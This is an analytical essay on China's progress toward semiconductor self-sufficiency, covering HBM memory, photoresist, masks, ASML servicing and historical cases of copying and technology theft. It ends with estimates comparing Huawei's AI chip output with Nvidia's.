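Reports conflict on how far China has got in making its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to *华为自研HBM突破封测瓶颈 昇腾产业链迎国产替代加速* (2026), published on the Chinese financial website CFi.CN on 5 December, the Ascend 950 series already contains HBM that Huawei developed itself. Ten days earlier, Downing (2026) wrote in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping its own without naming a source. The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* describes small quantities of HBM3E from CXMT, with an expansion planned for 2027. Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon were still testing the HBM3E.

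These reports are compatible if Huawei designs the memory and another company, possibly a foreign one, makes the dies. Huawei has no confirmed memory fab of its own. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) notes that Huawei denies reports that it is building some with SwaySure, a state-controlled memory maker. "Self-developed" HBM in a Huawei chip therefore doesn't show that China can make it in quantity, and the high prices suggest that it can't. As of early December 2026, the evidence best supports the view that Chinese companies make HBM only in samples and small batches. Epoch AI's estimate that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, would supply enough for about 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026 therefore looks high.

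Huawei will present a more ambitious design at a conference in San Francisco in February 2027. It has 4,096 data connections and five layers, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research*. With that many connections, the design could match the bandwidth of a stack of HBM3E even if each connection ran at only 2.3 gigabits a second. It could therefore make good use of the slower memory that China has.

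Huawei's stacking method is risky, however, because it bonds whole wafers together before cutting them up, so the manufacturer can't pick out the good dies first. If 90% of the dies on each of five wafers worked, 59% of the stacks would have no bad layer. At the 30% yield reported for CXMT's HBM3E dies, only 0.2% would. Spare circuits can rescue some faulty dies, but the method suits a fab with high yields. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) says it is unclear how close the design is to commercial production.

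### Photoresist, masks and design software

Photoresist may be the hardest material for China to do without. Japanese companies such as JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu supply most of the resist for advanced chips. According to the AI Futures Project, Chinese producers have less than 1% of the market in both immersion resist and the older 248 nm kind, and they have barely begun research on resists for EUV.

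A chemist can work out much of a resist's composition by analysing it. Making every batch alike and nearly free of metal contamination is harder. In 2019 a bad batch of resist spoiled so many wafers at TSMC that the company expected to lose about $550 million in sales that quarter. Fabs therefore test a new resist for months, and often have to readjust their exposure and etching too. Chinese fabs have had little reason to take that risk while Japan keeps selling. A determined programme could probably produce usable 193 nm resist within several years, since a chemical plant is far simpler than a lithography machine, but if Japan stopped selling, a fab's stock would spoil long before then.

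Mask blanks are easier to stockpile. A blank is the plate that a mask is made from, a very flat piece of quartz with a thin film that absorbs light. Japanese companies, especially Hoya and Shin-Etsu, lead the market for advanced blanks, and Chinese producers mostly supply blanks for older chips. A 7 nm chip might need 80 masks, so 50 new designs a year would take 4,000 blanks plus spares. A company could store several years' worth in one room. EUV blanks are much harder to make because they need dozens of nearly flawless reflecting layers, but China won't need many until it has EUV machines.

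The machines that write the pattern onto the blank are a longer-lasting obstacle. IMS Nanofabrication in Austria and NuFlare in Japan make the most advanced ones. IMS's machines use about 260,000 electron beams, while Hangzhou's Xizhi machine uses one. A single-beam machine is slower but still useful, because a fab prints thousands of wafers from each mask. China could write its most detailed masks on several slow machines if they were accurate enough.

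Design software doesn't get used up. In May 2025 the US government ordered Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to stop selling it to China without an export licence, then withdrew the order in early July. If the order had stayed in place, Chinese engineers could have kept using the programs they had until their software licences expired, or longer if they bypassed the licence checks. They would have missed updates, which matter most when a fab introduces a new process, because the software needs the rules for laying out circuits for that process.

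China has its own suppliers of chip design software, led by Empyrean, and Huawei said in 2023 that it and its partners had developed tools for chips at 14 nm and above. Chinese programs do some tasks well, but the American companies sell complete sets of tools that chipmakers have checked against years of finished chips. A Chinese replacement needs the same checks on SMIC's processes, which SMIC and Huawei can do without foreign help, so software looks easier to replace than photoresist or mask writers.

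### What would happen if ASML stopped servicing its machines

ASML's machines need constant attention. ASML's *Customer support* says that the company has around 10,000 customer support employees and that an idle machine can cost its owner thousands of euros a minute. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) estimates that China has 350 advanced ASML machines in operation. The Senate's version of the MATCH Act would end their servicing.

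In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would probably let some of ASML's servicing licences for China lapse at the end of that year, and that without support at least some of the machines could stop working as early as 2025. The report appears in SemiWiki's *Huawei, SMIC rely on ASML machines for advanced chipmaking*. In late 2026 Congress is still trying to end the servicing, so ASML has presumably kept at least part of it going.

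The first parts to fail would probably be in the laser. A DUV laser sends electrical pulses through a chamber of gas, and the pulses slowly erode the electrodes. If a chamber lasts 50 billion pulses and the laser fires 6,000 times a second for 30% of the time (all plausible values), the fab has to replace the chamber after less than 11 months. The seals and nozzles that hold the water under an immersion lens also wear out, as do pumps, filters and the table that holds the wafer. The lenses last much longer but gradually degrade under ultraviolet light.

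Local engineers could do much of the routine maintenance. ASML had over 1,600 employees, 12 warehouses and its own training and maintenance centres in China around the end of 2023, according to TechPowerUp. Many of these employees know how to clean the machines, refill the gas and replace worn modules. RSLaser, the Chinese light-source maker, might learn to make the laser parts. Engineers would find it much harder to replace a lens or realign the stages without ASML's parts and diagnostic software.

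Fabs could also take parts from some machines to repair others. If 20% of the 350 machines broke down each year for lack of a part, about 180 would be left after three years. If each stripped machine supplied parts for three others, the yearly loss would fall to 5% and about 300 would be left. But stripping works badly for parts that wear out at a predictable age, because the stripped machine's parts are worn too.

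Old machines can last a very long time with proper support. About 95% of ASML's PAS 5500 machines, a line that dates from the early 1990s, are still in use, according to ASML's *Revitalization through refurbishment*. Keeping them running depends on a steady supply of new and refurbished parts, which a ban would cut off.

China's output of advanced chips would not have to fall as fast as its number of working machines, because it could reserve its best machines and spare parts for AI chips and let production of ordinary chips shrink. By the earlier estimate, six of ASML's best immersion machines are enough for 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. Even if its machines ran at half that speed, China would need only about a dozen. Losing accuracy is a greater threat than losing machines, since a machine that drifts by 2 or 3 nm can still print a 28 nm chip but may ruin a 7 nm one.

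SMIC has shown that a fab can keep going without some of its suppliers. Bits&Chips' *ASML faces more restrictions in China* mentions that by 2024 American toolmakers were barred from servicing their most advanced machines in China. SMIC still brought out N+3 the following year. Lithography machines are harder to maintain than most, so this is only partial reassurance for China. A servicing ban would probably reduce output over several years, with expansion suffering first. Schilling argues in *Lithografie im Chipkrieg* that a ban could even help China. It might, for example, give Chinese makers of spare parts customers who have no alternative.

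### The slowest input

A chip needs all its inputs, so the scarcest one limits output. At the low estimate, China would have nearly 6 million good dies a year, enough for almost 3 million 910Cs. At eight stacks each, those chips would need about 23 million stacks of HBM, but CXMT might make only 4.7 million, enough for about 590,000 chips. Unless Huawei found more memory or used a slower kind, doubling SMIC's output would not increase the number of finished chips.

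The shortage could move back to processors within a few years. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2028. If CXMT also reached SK Hynix's yield, it could make about 52 million stacks a year, enough for 6.5 million chips. SMIC would then have to more than double its output to keep up. Epoch AI likewise expects Huawei's main constraint to shift by 2028 from memory supply towards each chip's performance.

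Huawei's main shortage has already shifted once, from processors to memory. It lacked processors after it lost TSMC as a supplier in 2020. It then got more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC despite the controls, according to Patel and colleagues, and ran short of memory instead. An export control on a plentiful input may therefore have no effect for years and become important later, when that input runs short.

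China can't be fully independent until it can make every input it needs, so forecasts for single technologies tend to make independence look too close. Suppose it needs five difficult inputs and has an 80% chance of making each one well enough by 2035. If those chances were unrelated, its chance of having all five by then would be only 33%. But the same government funds all five efforts, and progress in one often helps another, so the actual chance would be between 33% and 80%.

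Stockpiles can cover some of the gaps. If China lacked only mask blanks, it could buy several years' supply and make chips as if it were independent. It can't stockpile photoresist this way. Only continued sales from Japan keep photoresist from limiting Chinese output today, and if those sales stopped, it could become the scarcest input within a year.

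## Copying, hiring and theft as routes to the know-how

A stock of foreign parts runs out unless someone learns to make more. Chinese companies are developing the know-how themselves, but they can also try to take it from abroad by dismantling foreign products, hiring the people who designed them or stealing documents. Governments have tried these methods with bombs, warships, jet engines and Soviet computer chips, and the results varied widely.

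### What a dismantled machine shows

Engineers who take a lithography machine apart can see how its modules fit together, measure every part and identify the materials. An electron microscope shows the thickness of each molybdenum and silicon layer in a slice of an EUV mirror. Teardown laboratories examine chips the same way, which is how TechInsights described SMIC's N+3 process without SMIC's help.

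Tolerances, the deviations a designer allows, are harder to work out. If a shaft measures 10.003 mm, the designer may have wanted 10.003 mm to within a thousandth of a millimetre, or 10 mm to within a hundredth. Measuring fifty shafts from fifty machines would show how much the shafts vary in practice, but not how far they could vary before the machine failed. Someone copying the machine has to guess the tolerances or make every part as exactly as possible, at great expense.

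A copier can learn little from the parts about how they were made. Zeiss has to deposit dozens of even layers on a curved mirror and check its shape with instruments more accurate than the mirror. Those instruments stay in the factory, so the copier has to develop its own.

The finished copy also needs tuning. If a machine has 20 settings with five positions each, there are about 95 trillion combinations (5²⁰), far too many to try. An engineer who knows from experience which three settings cause a certain fault needs at most 125 trials (5³).

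In 2025 an unconfirmed report in the American magazine The National Interest described Chinese engineers who took apart an ASML DUV machine, could not get it working again and called ASML for help. Engineers can learn even from such failures. The AI Futures Project expects them to learn facts from taking the machines apart and practical skill from putting them back together, and China has hundreds of machines to practise on.

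### Knowledge that documents don't carry

Sociologists call this practical skill tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge consists of words or symbols, so people can copy it and send it to strangers. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words and perhaps cannot be, according to definitions by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not write instructions that would teach someone else to ride.

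The two sociologists studied nuclear weapons, which many people assume any competent physicist could build from published science. The physicists of the wartime Manhattan Project made a similar mistake. MacKenzie and Spinardi recall in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) that one of them advised a colleague not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually had several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

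In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain took even longer to make its own copy, with help from scientists who had worked on the original.

These dates exaggerate the effect of missing skill, because both countries also had to build reactors to make the plutonium. Fogbank, a material in American nuclear warheads, is a later and more telling case. From the 1990s the United States repeatedly failed to reproduce it. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had left. Restoring production took ten years and more than $90 million, according to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019).

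### Why fighters are harder to copy than battleships

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two Italian scholars of military technology, argue that copying advanced weapons has become harder over the past 150 years, despite global trade and computer hacking. An imitator needs laboratories, machine tools and skilled workers good enough to use foreign designs, and the know-how behind those designs. The growing complexity of weapons has made both harder to get.

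A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two of them may interfere with each other, so the number of possible problems grows faster than the number of parts. Five hundred parts form about 125,000 pairs, while 300,000 form 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but designers have to find the ones that do. Tolerances have also shrunk. Three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch could spoil a stealth aircraft's low visibility to radar.

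No single person knows how to build a system as complex as the F-35 fighter. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector from the later project could pass on only a small part of the knowledge. In *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli says that stolen designs may also be out of date, contain instructions that outsiders can't understand, or leave out how to combine the parts.

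A copier may also lack the tools to use what it has learned. An American spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. In the early 1980s Soviet buyers got better machines from Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, in breach of Western export rules. Soviet submarines became quieter, though experts dispute how much those machines contributed.

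The Gillis' main evidence is a comparison of two rising powers. Germany matched Dreadnought, the 1906 British battleship that made all others obsolete, in three to five years, even though its navy had ignored intelligence about the ship and held back research on turbines. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with far more access to foreign technology, through both trade and spying. Twenty years later, its J-20 was still inferior to the American F-22.

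Two cases are weak evidence for a general law, and China's lag was shorter than Germany's relative to the leader's own development time. Britain designed and built Dreadnought in about two years, so Germany's lag was roughly twice as long as the original project. The United States worked on the F-22 from 1981 to 2005, and the J-20 entered service in 2017, so China's lag was half as long as the original project, though its aircraft was worse. Fighters now take everyone longer to develop. But the delay in years is what matters for export controls, and a copier who needs 12 years is still much further behind than one who needs four.

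Robert Farley, an American political scientist, objected that China was already ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that any technology spreads as it matures, but that stealth had spread very slowly. They therefore predict that China will be delayed, but don't rule out that it will catch up.

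### What has happened to Chinese jet engines

Chinese engineers have worked on fighter engines since the 1980s. They may have started from the CFM56, an airliner engine China bought from the United States that decade, according to Hackaday's *80 Years From Invention, China Is Struggling With Jet Engines* (2020). Early versions of the resulting engine, the WS-10, fell well short of the Russian AL-31 it was meant to match. Cheung (2011) found that China had not begun serial production of the WS-10 and was importing Russian engines instead. In 2019 Mauro Gilli pointed out that China had spent more than $20 billion on engines in a decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

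Two years later China publicly showed a J-20 with Chinese engines (Li, 2026, *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A*). The J-15T, a fighter for aircraft carriers, also now has Chinese engines instead of Russian ones, according to Lenta.ru's *Стремление Китая отказаться от российских АЛ-31Ф оценили* (2026). An upgraded J-20A flew in rehearsals for the Zhuhai air show on 4 December 2026 (Newdick, 2026, *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*). China developed a more powerful engine, the WS-15, for this aircraft, but the switch to it is still the main open question, according to Jutarnji list's *FOTO Analitičari su ovo dugo čekali* (2026).

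The Gillis were right that the work would be slow. The AL-31 entered service in the mid-1980s, about 35 years before the J-20 flew in public with Chinese engines. The F-22 has had engines of the WS-15's class since 2005, so China is at least two decades behind in that class. But within two years of the 2019 explosions, it was clear that China would not stay dependent on Russia.

An air force can also tolerate engines that need frequent overhauls, which an airline can't. China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with French-American engines. A chip fab is more like an airline because it has to run its machines nearly all the time.

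### The centrifuge

Uranium enrichment is the main counterexample. A gas centrifuge is a tall cylinder that spins uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier atoms collect near the wall, and the lighter ones, which a bomb needs, stay nearer the middle. Each centrifuge separates them only slightly, so a plant passes the gas through thousands of centrifuges in turn.

The United States tried early to stop centrifuge technology from spreading. In 1954 it prohibited a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil, according to the National Security Archive (2015). Around 1960 it persuaded other Western countries to keep their research secret. But between 1958 and 1960 it had itself published reports by Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had helped develop the Soviet centrifuge as a prisoner of war.

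Kemp concludes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled goods. In a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), Kemp reports that 20 countries have acquired centrifuges and that 14 of them developed machines good enough for weapons without foreign assistance. They took 25 months on average, give or take 11, to get a design ready for mass production. The American and British teams never had more than 15 technical staff and needed about 15 months. Australia, the slowest, took almost six years with three to six people.

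Centrifuges were easier to produce than to design. A plant needs about 5,000 of them to make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one bomb. A small assembly line making 20 a day could build that many in under a year. The British hired milkmen to make the parts and powered their first centrifuges with hi-fi amplifiers.

Theft seems to have helped less than independent work. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole drawings of an advanced centrifuge from the Netherlands in 1975. The drawings lacked key manufacturing details, and Pakistan had to make so many compromises that its version performed worse than the simple machines other countries designed themselves. Kemp thinks the theft probably slowed Pakistan down. Hired engineers were more useful. Experienced Germans gave Iraq and South Africa sound help that advanced their programmes.

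Kemp's sample includes only countries that succeeded, so it can't show how often others failed. Kemp told MIT News that their own politics and bureaucracy had held back Libya and possibly Iraq (*3 Questions*). These problems are far less severe in China.

The centrifuge is nevertheless a poor guide to lithography, as a comparison with EUV shows.

| | Basic centrifuge plant | EUV lithography |
|---|---|---|
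| Who developed it | 10 to 20 engineers | ASML and about 5,000 suppliers |
| Time to a usable design | About 2 years | 9 to 11 years to a demonstration machine, 23 to commercial 5 nm chips |
| Cost | About $20 million for the plant | About €180 million for one machine |
| If one part fails | The plant loses one centrifuge in 5,000 | The machine may stop |
| Output needed | 25 kg of uranium a year | Hundreds of thousands of large chips a year |
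| Change in what users need | Almost none since 1945 | A new process node every two or three years |

The plant's cost is Kemp's figure, as quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). The last row may matter most. Kemp points out in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) that the technology for making nuclear weapons has stood still while countries' industrial abilities have grown. A bomb-maker in 2026 can still use a 1960s design, but a chip company could not sell chips from the 1960s.

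### The Soviet attempt to copy Western chips

In the early 1960s Boris Malin, a Soviet semiconductor expert, brought home an SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits from Texas Instruments. Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics, told Malin and other engineers to copy it "one-for-one" within three months, according to Chris Miller's *Chip War*, quoted in CPU Shack's *Soviet’s First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025). By some Russian accounts, the work took about three years.

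Copying became general policy. According to an essay reposted by Free Market Alternative (2022), Soviet factories used chipmaking tools that measured in inches, although the country was metric, because this made American chips easier to copy. When engineers in Zelenograd, the closed city at the centre of the industry, wanted to develop their own design, their superiors told them to copy an American one instead, Asia Times (2022) reports.

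The approximate dates of Soviet versions of Intel's processors show how the lag changed.

| Intel processor | Transistors | Intel's version | Soviet version | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8080 | About 5,000 | 1974 | 1977 | 3 years |
| 8086 | 29,000 | 1978 | About 1985 | 7 years |
| 80286 | 134,000 | 1982 | About 1990 | 8 years |

Intel's next processor, the 386 of 1985, had 275,000 transistors, and the Soviet Union collapsed without having copied it. The lag grew as the chips became more complicated, which fits Gilli and Gilli's argument. The dates also make the Soviet industry look better than it was, because they mark the first copies and don't show how few good copies the factories made.

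Spying did not close the Soviet Union's gap with the United States in chipmaking. The KGB set up a unit for stealing technology in 1963, but about half the military secrets it stole were too advanced for Soviet planners to use, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *In Russia, the Chips are Down*. Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US* reports that the CIA also arranged for many of the American chips that reached Zelenograd to be faulty.

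Miller, a historian, blames the Soviet Union's lag in chipmaking on copying and economic policy. A copier starts only when the original is finished, and by the time the copy works, the leader has moved on. Unlike the United States, the Soviet Union had no huge civilian market to pay for research, and it could not draw on cheap labour in Southeast Asia or expertise in Europe and Japan. The Western embargo, run through a committee called CoCom, added to the difficulty. Soviet agents smuggled in many Western machines but could not get regular servicing, spare parts and pure chemicals for them.

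Isolation, some of it self-imposed, seems to explain the Soviet failure better than copying does. Samsung began making memory chips in the 1980s with a design licensed from Micron, and TSMC grew out of a programme that had licensed American technology, yet both caught up. They could buy the best machines, sell to demanding foreign customers and hire engineers trained in the United States, while Soviet factories worked in secret for the military.

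China has the civilian market that the Soviet Union lacked, and its engineers have spent decades working with foreign suppliers and customers. Export controls put China in the same position as the Soviet Union only for the machines it can't buy, above all EUV lithography machines.

### Hiring and theft in the chip industry

SMIC relied on people from TSMC almost from the start. In 2003 TSMC sued SMIC, alleging that it had hired more than 100 TSMC employees and asked some of them to bring trade secrets. SMIC settled for $175 million in 2005, and paid another $200 million plus shares after it lost a second case in 2009.

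SMIC's most important recruit was Liang Mong Song, a senior TSMC researcher who left in 2009 and later helped Samsung develop its 14 nm process. Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC in October 2017. According to the AI Futures Project, Liang and the engineers who came along made SMIC a global player. Liang submitted a resignation letter in 2020 but stayed at the company. In the letter, Liang wrote that the team had developed five generations of technology, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in three years, and that this normally takes at least ten.

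The gain looks smaller when measured by when chips reached customers. TSMC took seven years to get from 28 nm (2011) to 7 nm (2018). SMIC already had a basic 28 nm process when Liang arrived, and it shipped 7 nm chips about four and a half years later. SMIC was two or three years faster at most, partly because it knew what had worked at TSMC and could buy machines that already existed. It was about four years behind TSMC at 28 nm and again at 7 nm. Liang probably stopped the lag from growing, which was an achievement given that SMIC had no EUV.

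Stealing documents has had more uneven results. American prosecutors accused engineers who left Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary of taking its memory designs to UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker that was developing DRAM for Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese company. In October 2018 the US government cut Jinhua off from American equipment. Without it, Jinhua could not use whatever it knew about Micron's designs, and its fab soon came almost to a halt. UMC pleaded guilty to a trade-secret charge in 2020, and an American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024.

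CXMT kept its access to machines and did much better. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung's DRAM technology to CXMT. They alleged that a former Samsung researcher had copied hundreds of process steps by hand, and they estimated that Samsung had spent five years developing the process. If the allegations are true, CXMT saved at most five years, and probably two or three, because it still had to adapt the steps to its own machines and raise its yields. CXMT had also legally bought technology that had belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker.

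In another South Korean case, prosecutors in 2023 accused a former Samsung executive of using stolen plans to try to build a copy of Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, near the original. The main investor withdrew and the copy was never finished.

Chinese hackers have also broken into ASML's systems several times, according to the AI Futures Project. ASML disclosed in its 2022 annual report that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology, but it did not consider the loss material to its business, according to another Asia Times article. Earlier, former employees in California had taken software for optimising masks to a start-up called XTAL, and a court there awarded ASML $845 million in 2019. Such software improves the printed pattern but does not help build the machine.

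People with ASML experience have contributed more. In a 2021 CSET survey, seven industry experts rated talent with technical know-how as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. Lin Nan, a scientist who worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, now leads a Chinese team developing EUV light sources. In a 2025 paper, the team reported turning 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, about three-fifths of the 5.5% that a commercial machine needs. Hiring Lin was ordinary scientific recruitment, and Asia Times found no evidence that he was the employee in ASML's report.

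The savings are rough estimates, but they show how much the cases differ.

| Case | What changed hands | Years probably saved |
|---|---|---|
| Liang's team at SMIC | People | 2 to 3 |
| Samsung's DRAM process at CXMT | People and documents, as alleged | 2 to 3, at most 5 |
| Micron's DRAM designs and Jinhua | Documents, as alleged | None |
| The planned copy of Samsung's Xi'an plant | Building plans, as alleged | None |
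| ASML's data loss of 2022 | Documents | Few or none |
| Former ASML staff on the Shenzhen EUV prototype | People and parts | 0 to 7, depending on when the project began |

The table probably understates what theft achieves, because it contains only cases that a company or prosecutor discovered.

Companies also have limited means of keeping their people, and it is much harder for a government to stop an employee from leaving than to stop a 150-tonne machine at a port. ASML restricts which employees can work on EUV, but privacy laws make it hard to track those who leave, and the company can rarely enforce a contract once someone is in China.

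### What makes copying succeed

Machines with more parts generally take longer to copy. Small teams mastered the centrifuge in about two years, while China needed two decades for a stealth fighter. By VerWey's count, an EUV machine has 100,000 parts, fewer than a modern fighter, but some of them have to be accurate to less than a nanometre. Chinese toolmakers have therefore done best with etching and cleaning machines, which are simpler than lithography machines and were already familiar to engineers trained at foreign companies.

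The need for volume makes tacit knowledge more important. An AI programme needs hundreds of thousands of chips, so its machines have to run day and night and most of the chips have to work, whereas a bomb programme succeeds with a few dozen kilograms of uranium, however wasteful the process. Bought or stolen designs help least with keeping the machines running and making chips that work. Hired engineers help more, but they need machines to work on, which is why Jinhua's fab stopped and CXMT's did not.

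Whether a country can catch up by copying a machine depends on how quickly the original improves. An immersion machine good enough for 7 nm chips has hardly had to change since ASML introduced one in 2015, so China can work toward a fixed design. But a Chinese copy of today's EUV machine would be competing with a much faster one by the time it was ready.

But a country has to keep up with the newest chips only if it wants to match the leader. If it wants enough computing for one particular AI system, it could succeed even by copying slowly, because it can settle on an older process and improve its yield for years, much as bomb-makers settled on the simple centrifuge.

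## Whether the gap between leader and follower closes

A follower can copy everything the leader makes and still stay behind, provided the leader keeps inventing. Krugman (1979), in *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income*, described this with two countries, one that invents products and one that can only copy them. The total number of products grows at a rate *i*, and each year the follower learns to make a fraction *t* of the products that only the leader could make before:

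new products a year = *i* × all products

copied products a year = *t* × leader-only products

The ratio of leader-only products to shared ones settles at *i*/*t* from any starting point, and a new product stays exclusive for 1/*t* years on average. The University of Verona lecture notes *The Krugman model with product innovation* give the derivation.

Suppose *i* is 20% and *t* is 25%, so the ratio settles at 0.8. The leader alone can make 400 products, and both countries can make another 500. In one year the leader invents 180 products (20% of 900) and the follower copies 100 (25% of 400). The leader now has 480 products to itself and shares 600, so the ratio is still 0.8 and the follower is no closer to catching up.

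If the leader stops inventing, *i* falls to zero. The follower still copies a quarter of the remaining exclusive products each year, which leaves 127 of the original 400 after four years and 23 after ten. Export controls that halved *t* would slow the decline, leaving 105 after ten years. In this model, controls can make a lead larger and longer, but the lead is permanent only if the leader keeps inventing.

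Krugman took the rates of invention and imitation as given. Grossman and Helpman (1989), in *Endogenous Product Cycles*, derived them from companies' decisions. Companies invent when they expect profits to cover development costs, and the risk of imitation lowers those expected profits. Imitators copy only when they expect to profit from it. Export controls therefore affect both rates in more than one way. They deny Chinese chipmakers the best machines but also give Chinese toolmakers customers they never had before. They protect American companies from some imitation but take away sales that would have paid for research. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls. Demand elsewhere has since grown so fast that the loss has hardly slowed Nvidia down.

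Krugman's model fits chips imperfectly because its follower can copy products in any order, while each process node builds on the one before. China's copying rate, *t*, was high enough for 7 nm chips that it copied them in about five years. For 3 nm chips, *t* will stay close to zero until China has EUV machines.

### Whether each new node still brings as much

Transistor density is growing more slowly than it used to. TSMC's 7 nm process of 2018 fitted about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre. N3P, a 3 nm process that went into production in 2024, fits 224 million, so density grew by about 16% a year. Nvidia is expected to use A16, a 1.6 nm-class process, for its chips of 2028. Epoch AI expects two stacked layers of A16 to hold over 500 million transistors per square millimetre, or a little over 250 million per layer. Density per layer would then have grown by only a few per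 cent a year between 2024 and 2028.

The memory cells inside processors have nearly stopped shrinking. A standard memory cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres in both TSMC's 5 nm process and N3E, its main 3 nm process. TSMC advertised about 30% more density for a typical chip when it moved from 5 nm to 3 nm, but only about 15% for the move from 3 nm to 2 nm.

Transistors are getting harder to shrink for physical reasons. A transistor's gate has to stop the current when the transistor is off, and current leaks past a gate that is too short. The channels in the newest transistors are only a few dozen layers of atoms thick. Thinner wires also have more resistance, which wastes power and slows signals. But progress continues in other respects. TSMC promised that its 2 nm process would use 25–30% less power at the same speed, which matters a great deal for data centres.

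When chip density improves more slowly, the same density gap represents a longer lag in years. TSMC's best process is about twice as dense as SMIC's, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until 2030. Density takes less than five years to double if it grows 16% a year, but 14 years if it grows 5%. A growing lag could therefore be a sign that the leader is running out of improvements.

If TSMC stopped advancing completely in 2030, its lead over SMIC could only shrink. But SMIC would still need EUV machines to catch up, and the AI Futures Project does not expect China to make 5 nm chips with its own EUV machines before 2037. TSMC would therefore stay ahead for most of the 2030s.

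Transistor density also explains less of Nvidia's lead than the attention to process nodes suggests. Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 petaflops (13.5 million billion operations a second) with 4-bit numbers, the shortest common format in AI, while Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 2. The B300 is made on a version of TSMC's 5 nm process, which is only about 1.2 times as dense as SMIC's N+3, and has about twice as much silicon as the Ascend. Density and silicon area together account for a factor of 2.4 in the 6.75-fold performance gap. The remaining factor of 2.8 comes from the chip's design, clock speed and power supply. Some of that also depends on the process, because more efficient transistors can run faster without overheating. But Nvidia could keep improving its chips for years after transistors stopped shrinking.

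### The gap in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Because memory is Huawei's scarcest input, Epoch AI worked out how many chips each source of memory could support:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with slower memory that is not HBM
- 430,000 older 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM

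Epoch AI then converted Huawei's 1.5 million chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their arithmetic speed with that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. A 950 counts as about 0.5 of an H100 and a 910C as about 0.76. Huawei's total is 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. Even at the favourable end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei's total is only 6% of Nvidia's.

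The conversion probably overstates Huawei's output, because it uses theoretical chip speeds, and Nvidia's software gets its chips closer to those speeds than Huawei's does. The estimate also leaves out other companies in China and elsewhere. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI chip production at about 80%, which would make China's total 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If Nvidia makes 60% of the world's new AI computing power, which is plausible, China makes about 3%.

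McGuire compared the same two companies nine months earlier, using the performance figures in their published roadmaps. McGuire assumed that Nvidia would make 4.5 million chips in 2025 and 50% more in each of the next two years, and, in a case generous to Huawei, that Huawei would make 800,000 in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's still fell from 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. With half as many Huawei chips, that share started at under 3% and fell to 1% by 2027.

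The two studies agree closely, but both rely on the companies' plans, so they are not independent evidence. Huawei has already changed its plans. In September 2026 it said it would launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). The 960DT is now three quarters ahead of the old schedule and the 960PR one quarter ahead (杨, *2026华为全联接大会：昇腾960芯片提前研发就绪*, 2026).

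How far Huawei's new chips will trail Nvidia's depends on the number format. Huawei says that a cluster of 4,096 of them will deliver 8 exaflops with 8-bit numbers, or about 2 petaflops a chip. That equals Nvidia's H100 and would put Huawei five years behind. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR's 4-bit performance is twice what Huawei had planned. That would be about 8 petaflops, close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024, and would put Huawei three years behind. Both figures matter because AI companies increasingly run their models with 4-bit numbers but do much of their training with longer ones.

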